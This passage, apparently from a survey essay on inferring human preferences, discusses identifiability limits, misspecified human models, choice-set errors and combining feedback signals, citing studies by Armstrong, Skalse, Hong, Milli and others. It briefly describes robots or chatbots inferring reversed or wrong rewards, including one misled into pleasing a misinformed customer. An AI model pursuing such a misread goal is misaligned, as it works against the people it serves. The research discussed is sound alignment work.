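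## Second dispute: can data reveal the right interpretation, and what does a wrong one cost?

In the dog experiments, the researchers told the teachers what the dog should learn, so they could check each interpretation against a known goal. A robot in someone's home sees only what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation is enough for the robot to work out both what she wants and how her signals relate to her wishes, unless it also makes assumptions about her.

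### Three accounts of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann split any account of a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what she wants. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skills, habits and biases. An account fits if

p(R) = π,

where π is the policy she follows. Suppose she steers the robot right from every cell. Three accounts fit perfectly.

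| Account | What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Moves to the right | Picks the move she likes best | Move right |
| Anti-rational | Moves to the left | Picks the move she likes least | Move left |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows the fixed rule "go right" | Anything |

All three predict the same move in every cell, so watching her for longer can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot knows her complete policy π, including what she would do in situations that never arise, but every possible reward function still fits π if the planner ignores the reward and always produces π. The bump into the wall that settled the meaning of "dax" and "wug" doesn't rule out the anti-rational account either, because someone who always picks what she likes least would avoid the wall if bumping into it were her favourite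 thing.

A robot that knows nothing about her reward can't act safely either. Suppose it makes a single move, left or right, and each direction could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Either move could lose her 2 compared with the other, and tossing a coin could lose her 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

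### Why the simplest account is no better

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, so no account that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three accounts in the table come close to this limit. The rational account, for example, is the policy plus two short instructions: give a reward of 1 to whatever move the policy picks and 0 to the others, then choose the move with the highest reward.

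A realistic account might include her wish to have the robot at its charger, but it would also have to include where her choices fall short of that aim and by how much. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account would include such details for every bias. People also disagree about which choices count as mistakes, so the policy alone does not supply these details.

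Even a realistic account of a person's behaviour has an alternative of almost the same length. The alternative reverses the sign of the reward function and uses a planner that reverses it back, so the predicted behaviour stays the same. A robot that adopted this alternative would pursue the exact opposite of what the person wants.

The existence of the twin follows from simple algebra, but the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. Program length also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true account is a single symbol. Their result therefore covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

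### Weak assumptions and harmless ambiguities

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly infer what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

Two methods for learning what signals mean already use weak assumptions to rule out a fully reversed interpretation. Interaction-grounded learning assumes that random actions usually fail, and Iturrate and colleagues' cursor program relied partly on the knowledge that brain signals are stronger after errors. It is less clear whether weak assumptions can also separate a mild bias from a mild preference. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations in similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge,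 according to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

Further evidence could come from how a person reaches her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But this works only if a variable called "cards" stands for the cards. With a human Alice, one would first have to learn what the activity in her brain represents, which is another problem of interpretation.

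Another reply is that many ambiguities don't matter. If two reward functions lead to the same policy, the robot doesn't need to know which one is right. This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann directly, because the rational and anti-rational accounts imply opposite moves. But once a designer has settled on a model of how people choose, ignoring ambiguities that don't affect the policy greatly reduces what the robot still has to learn.

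### What unlimited data leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which ambiguities remain when the model of the person is correct and the robot has unlimited data of one kind.

| Kind of data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Almost everything except which actions are best in the states she visits |
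| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β | Any added potential, and how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of pieces of behaviour of any length | Only the reward for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of the same pieces | The scale of the rewards, and in some environments almost everything except their order |

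A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' film example. If she always picks the better of two clips, the robot learns only which is better, but if she sometimes picks the worse one, the robot can also work out by how much.

The robot needs this information when results depend on chance. Suppose it has to choose between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A, which is better, and C, which is worse. If A, B and C are worth 3, 1 and 0, the coin toss is the better choice because it averages 1.5. If they are worth 3, 2 and 0, B is the better choice, although the order of the three outcomes is the same. However, the robot can learn the sizes only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly and it sees many judgements of each pair.

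Chatbot training has a milder form of this ambiguity. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, which is enough for a chatbot that only has to choose between answers to the same question.

**A change in the environment can make a harmless ambiguity harmful.** Suppose the floor in cell 3 is slippery, so moving right takes the robot to cell 4 half the time and otherwise leaves it in cell 3. One reward function gives 1 for reaching cell 4 and 0 for slipping. Another gives the reverse. Moving right has an average reward of 0.5 under both, so a person would steer the robot the same way under either. Once someone repairs the floor, moving right gives 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

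Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. If the robot's data depend only on action values, as demonstrations do, the inferred reward for those actions could be anything. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where a move ends. The problem disappears if the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action. A person could also resolve it by comparing a slip directly with a success.

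Combining two kinds of data helps when each resolves something the other leaves unknown. But within one environment, most kinds of data leave similar things unknown. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest collecting data in several environments, which fits Larian and colleagues' results with complementary layouts.

### When a slightly wrong model gives a very wrong reward

These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong model does no harm if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for someone with an equivalent reward function. Otherwise, the robot can infer the wrong reward function.

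A wrong β passes this test. If a person's β is 3 and the robot assumes 1, it infers rewards three times too large, which doesn't change the best policy. A wrong discount factor can fail the test. Suppose a run ends at either end of the row, and cell 4 is worth 1 to the person and cell 1 is worth 0.6. From cell 2, the robot reaches cell 1 in one step and cell 4 in two. If her discount factor is 0.5, she steers left, because 0.6 is more than 0.5 × 1. A robot that assumes she plans well with a factor of 0.9 infers that cell 1 is worth at least 0.9 times as much to her as cell 4. If it then plans for her with that factor, it goes left, although going right is worth 0.9 and going left only 0.6.

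Going right is the better choice only if her impatience is a mistake. If she cares less about what comes later, going left was the better choice. The robot can't tell from her behaviour which is true, so it again needs a normative assumption.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to measure how much such mistakes harm reward inference. When the robot knew how a simulated person was irrational, some biases made her reward harder to infer and others made it easier. Treating everyone as Boltzmann-rational harmed inference much more than any bias the robot knew about. In one case, the person planned at most four steps ahead and did not see a larger reward further away. The robot took her choice of the nearer reward as evidence that it was nearly as good as the larger one.

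Researchers disagree about how bad the result can be when the assumed model of the person is only slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, any set of demonstrations could have come from a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, while the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof changes how likely the person is to choose the exact actions in the data. Each of these actions makes up a tiny part of her behaviour, so the changes barely affect her overall difference from the model, but the robot's inference depends entirely on those actions. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

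They also prove a more encouraging result. Let θ* be the true reward parameters, θ̃ the inferred ones, and D the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The result requires that once an increase in a reward parameter has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

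Hong and colleagues simulated people who were overconfident about their control, short-sighted or still learning. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model of the person. They then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot inferred the pad's position more accurately as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played.

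This test was easy in some respects. The robot had to infer only one number, and the "true human" was a program trained to imitate all ten players together. The test also moved the assumed model directly towards the true one, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another bias that the first had been cancelling out.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that very mild errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the reward. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions. Under that measure, multiplying every reward by 100 moves a reward function a long way without changing the best policy, while two reward functions with tiny values can be very close and still lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a distance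 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

Both results can be true, because Skalse and Abate describe what is possible in general and Hong and colleagues describe what happened in a few tasks. Neither shows how often real people differ from the standard models in the harmful ways.

### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

A cook who washes her hands conspicuously may be trying to teach an observer, or she may just be cleaning them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal robot, which assumes that people are simply doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are choosing their actions to teach it.

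In their example, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is only trying to get somewhere takes each route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose both robots start from even odds and see someone take the pavement. The literal robot becomes 67% confident that grass is forbidden, while the pedagogic robot becomes certain. If the person was only walking home, the pedagogic robot's certainty is unjustified. If she was teaching, the literal robot has learned less than it could have, but it still considers the correct answer more likely.

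Milli and Dragan prove that, under their definitions, a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot with a teacher. The literal robot is the best possible partner for someone who isn't teaching, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person. A teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as someone who isn't teaching does.

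They tested this on the coloured-tile routes from *Showing versus Doing*, in which some of the 60 participants were teaching and the others were not. Each robot had to identify the right reward function out of eight. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the teachers, but this difference was not significant.

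One reason may be that the pedagogic model described only 70.0% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with the same mix of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. Real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

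A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour predicted people's routes much better but did not improve the pedagogic robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small example, which compares two models of people who have one of two aims and can behave in three ways. The first model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the second does, but the second is better at identifying people's aims, with a likelihood of 0.148 compared with 0.125. (The 0.148 corrects a wrong exponent in the paper's formula.) The second model does better because its error offsets the robot's false assumption that both aims are equally common, when one is twice as common as the other. Correcting one false assumption can therefore make a robot worse at identifying people's aims if others remain.

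### Options the person never had

The reward-rational approach requires the robot to know what else a person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she did not notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

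Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four grid worlds that contained lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person demonstrated the best route open to her, and the robot inferred her reward assuming she had chosen from a different set of routes. They ran 24 tests for each of five kinds of mistake. Regret is the number of points the robot lost compared with one that knew her real options.

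| Was the best route open to her? | The robot's assumed options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real options missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra options included | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing and some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Extra options included | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing and some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong choice set often made no difference. The first two rows show equal and opposite regret because swapping the person's options with the robot's turns one kind of mistake into the other. In the last row, a few cases of very high regret raised the average, and the highest was 24.7 points.

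These disasters happen when the person picks the best of several bad options and the robot mistakes it for the worst of several good ones. Suppose she can choose between routes with 10 and 12 lava squares, and she picks the one with 10. The robot wrongly believes the other route had only 2. It considers two hypotheses, that each lava square is worth +0.1 to her or that each is worth −0.1. If β = 1 and the robot starts out considering these equally likely, it becomes 69% confident that she likes lava. If it had known her real options, it would have been 55% confident that she dislikes it.

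In a fifth grid world, a small and natural bias lowered the score by 0.67 points. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava, but the robot's model of her also included routes that avoided both the goal and the lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should include too many options rather than too few, because this makes the case in the last row less likely. But extra options misled the robot in the peanut example. The shopper had only one packet to choose from, so that packet could be the worst option in the robot's larger set. Adding options protects the robot only if its set also includes the bad options the person rejected.

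### Corrupting one signal at a time

A robot that learns from several kinds of signal might be able to correct a mistake about one of them. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAVRL* with simulated comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. Their method looks for a single reward function that explains all the signals, using a separate probability formula for each kind. They then changed how one kind of signal was produced without changing its formula. For example, the simulated person compared clips almost at random (β = 0.01), while the robot assumed she was fairly reliable (β = 5).

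The table shows average scores over ten runs in two grid worlds, before and after the change. A score of 100 means near-optimal behaviour, and 0 means random behaviour.

| Corrupted signal | Cliff world, alone | Cliff world, with the others | Sparse world, alone | Sparse world, with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
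| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| All four | | 100 → 43 | | 100 → 50 |

The other signals made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. Corrupting the demonstrations alone did about as much damage as corrupting everything. The robot had only one demonstration in these worlds, but it assumed that the demonstrator was close to perfect, which probably gave that demonstration too much influence for the other signals to correct. In a third world, the score fell less, from 95 to 73. With only ten runs and standard errors of up to 17 points, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

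Part of the protection came from having more data. The combined method learned from 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while each of the other methods had only its own share of these signals. In a separate test without corruption, Baur and colleagues limited every method to 64 signals. The combination of all four kinds scored only 62 in the cliff world and 53 in the sparse world, and some methods that used a single kind of signal scored higher.

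The corrupted signals were also mostly noisier or rarer than the robot expected. Baur and colleagues did not test a robot that misunderstood what a signal was about, for instance by taking a comparison with its usual behaviour as a judgement of the whole run. Such a mistake could push the inferred reward consistently in one direction and might be harder to correct using the other signals.

### Four remedies and what they assume

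A robot could estimate how reliable its teacher is instead of relying on a fixed number. Baur and colleagues say their method allows this, and it might have prevented much of the damage in their test, but they did not try it. But behaviour alone can't reveal reliability. Under the Boltzmann formula, someone who cares twice as much about the result acts exactly like someone who is twice as careful. In a choice between left and right, a teacher who is right 80% of the time and wants the robot to go right gives the same labels as one who is right 20% of the time and wants it to go left. The robot therefore needs something to check the teacher's answers against, such as a few tasks whose goal it already knows. It also has to assume that her mistakes are random, because someone who makes the same mistake every time, like the shopper who overlooks the cheap peanuts every week, would look very reliable.

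Keeping several interpretations open lets the robot revise its interpretation as it gets more data. Suppose it has learned to walk straight to cell 4 and is considering two equally likely explanations of how the person uses the button. If she judges it by a fixed standard, she stays silent for a whole run 10% of the time. If she compares it with its recent runs, she stays silent 90% of the time. After two silent runs, the odds are 81 to 1 that she is comparing it with its recent runs. But if the robot had also considered that she might have left the room, and had started with equal odds for all three explanations, it would put the chance that she has left at 55%. The robot's confidence depends on whether the right explanation was among those it considered. Considering several training strategies helped I-SABL, but mixing two models of the teacher did not help Milli and Dragan's pedagogic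 robot.

The robot could also act in a way that distinguishes the explanations. If it moves left for a few runs and then right again, a person who compares it with its recent behaviour should start pressing. This takes time, and a deliberate mistake may be too dangerous with a car or a power tool. Asking the person is usually quicker and safer. Freedman and colleagues propose that robots check an unlikely choice set with the person, but they have not tested this. A shopper can easily answer "Did you see the other packet?", but she may not know what standard she uses to judge a robot. Her answer is another signal that the robot has to interpret, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the wording of a question can change what people choose. Still, an open question such as "Why did you choose that one?" can bring up an explanation that the designer never thought of, which the robot could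 not find by reweighting the explanations it already has.

Combining signals has the best experimental support of the four, although only in simulation. The method assumes that different signals go wrong in different ways. But a customer who wrongly believes that her new television has 8K resolution may praise the chatbot, rate it highly and prefer it to an honest one, and all three signals would mislead the chatbot in the same direction. A signal she gives after watching the television would help more than a fourth signal given beforehand.

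### Measuring the cost with real people

The people in these tests of wrong models were simulated, except for the 60 whose routes Milli and Dragan reused and the ten who played Lunar Lander. To find out how much misspecification matters in practice, researchers would need real people whose goals are known to the researchers but not to the agents. Each participant could receive a private goal and a bonus that depends on how well the agent achieves it in the end. She would then teach the agent through demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, and the researchers would record which options she had noticed each time.

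The researchers could train agents on the same signals under different interpretations and gradually increase the amount of data. More data reduces the effect of random mistakes but does not correct a wrong interpretation. If the agents' results converged, designers could worry less about interpretation and collect more feedback. If a gap remained or grew, more feedback would not be enough. Comparing that gap with the performance lost by halving the data would show whether interpretation or data collection deserves more effort.

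Each agent would also have to work in an environment different from the one it learned in, because some ambiguities do no harm until the environment changes. Some participants would need to teach their agent live so they could notice and correct misunderstandings. To test the remedies, the researchers could let some of the agents taught live ask a limited number of questions and give the others the same amount of extra feedback instead.

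Assigned goals would make the results easy to score, but they would leave out people who are unsure what they want. A second study could let people use agents for their own work over several weeks, with the interpretation changing at random from week to week. Participants would judge the results after seeing the consequences, and independent experts would judge the same results without knowing which interpretation produced them.
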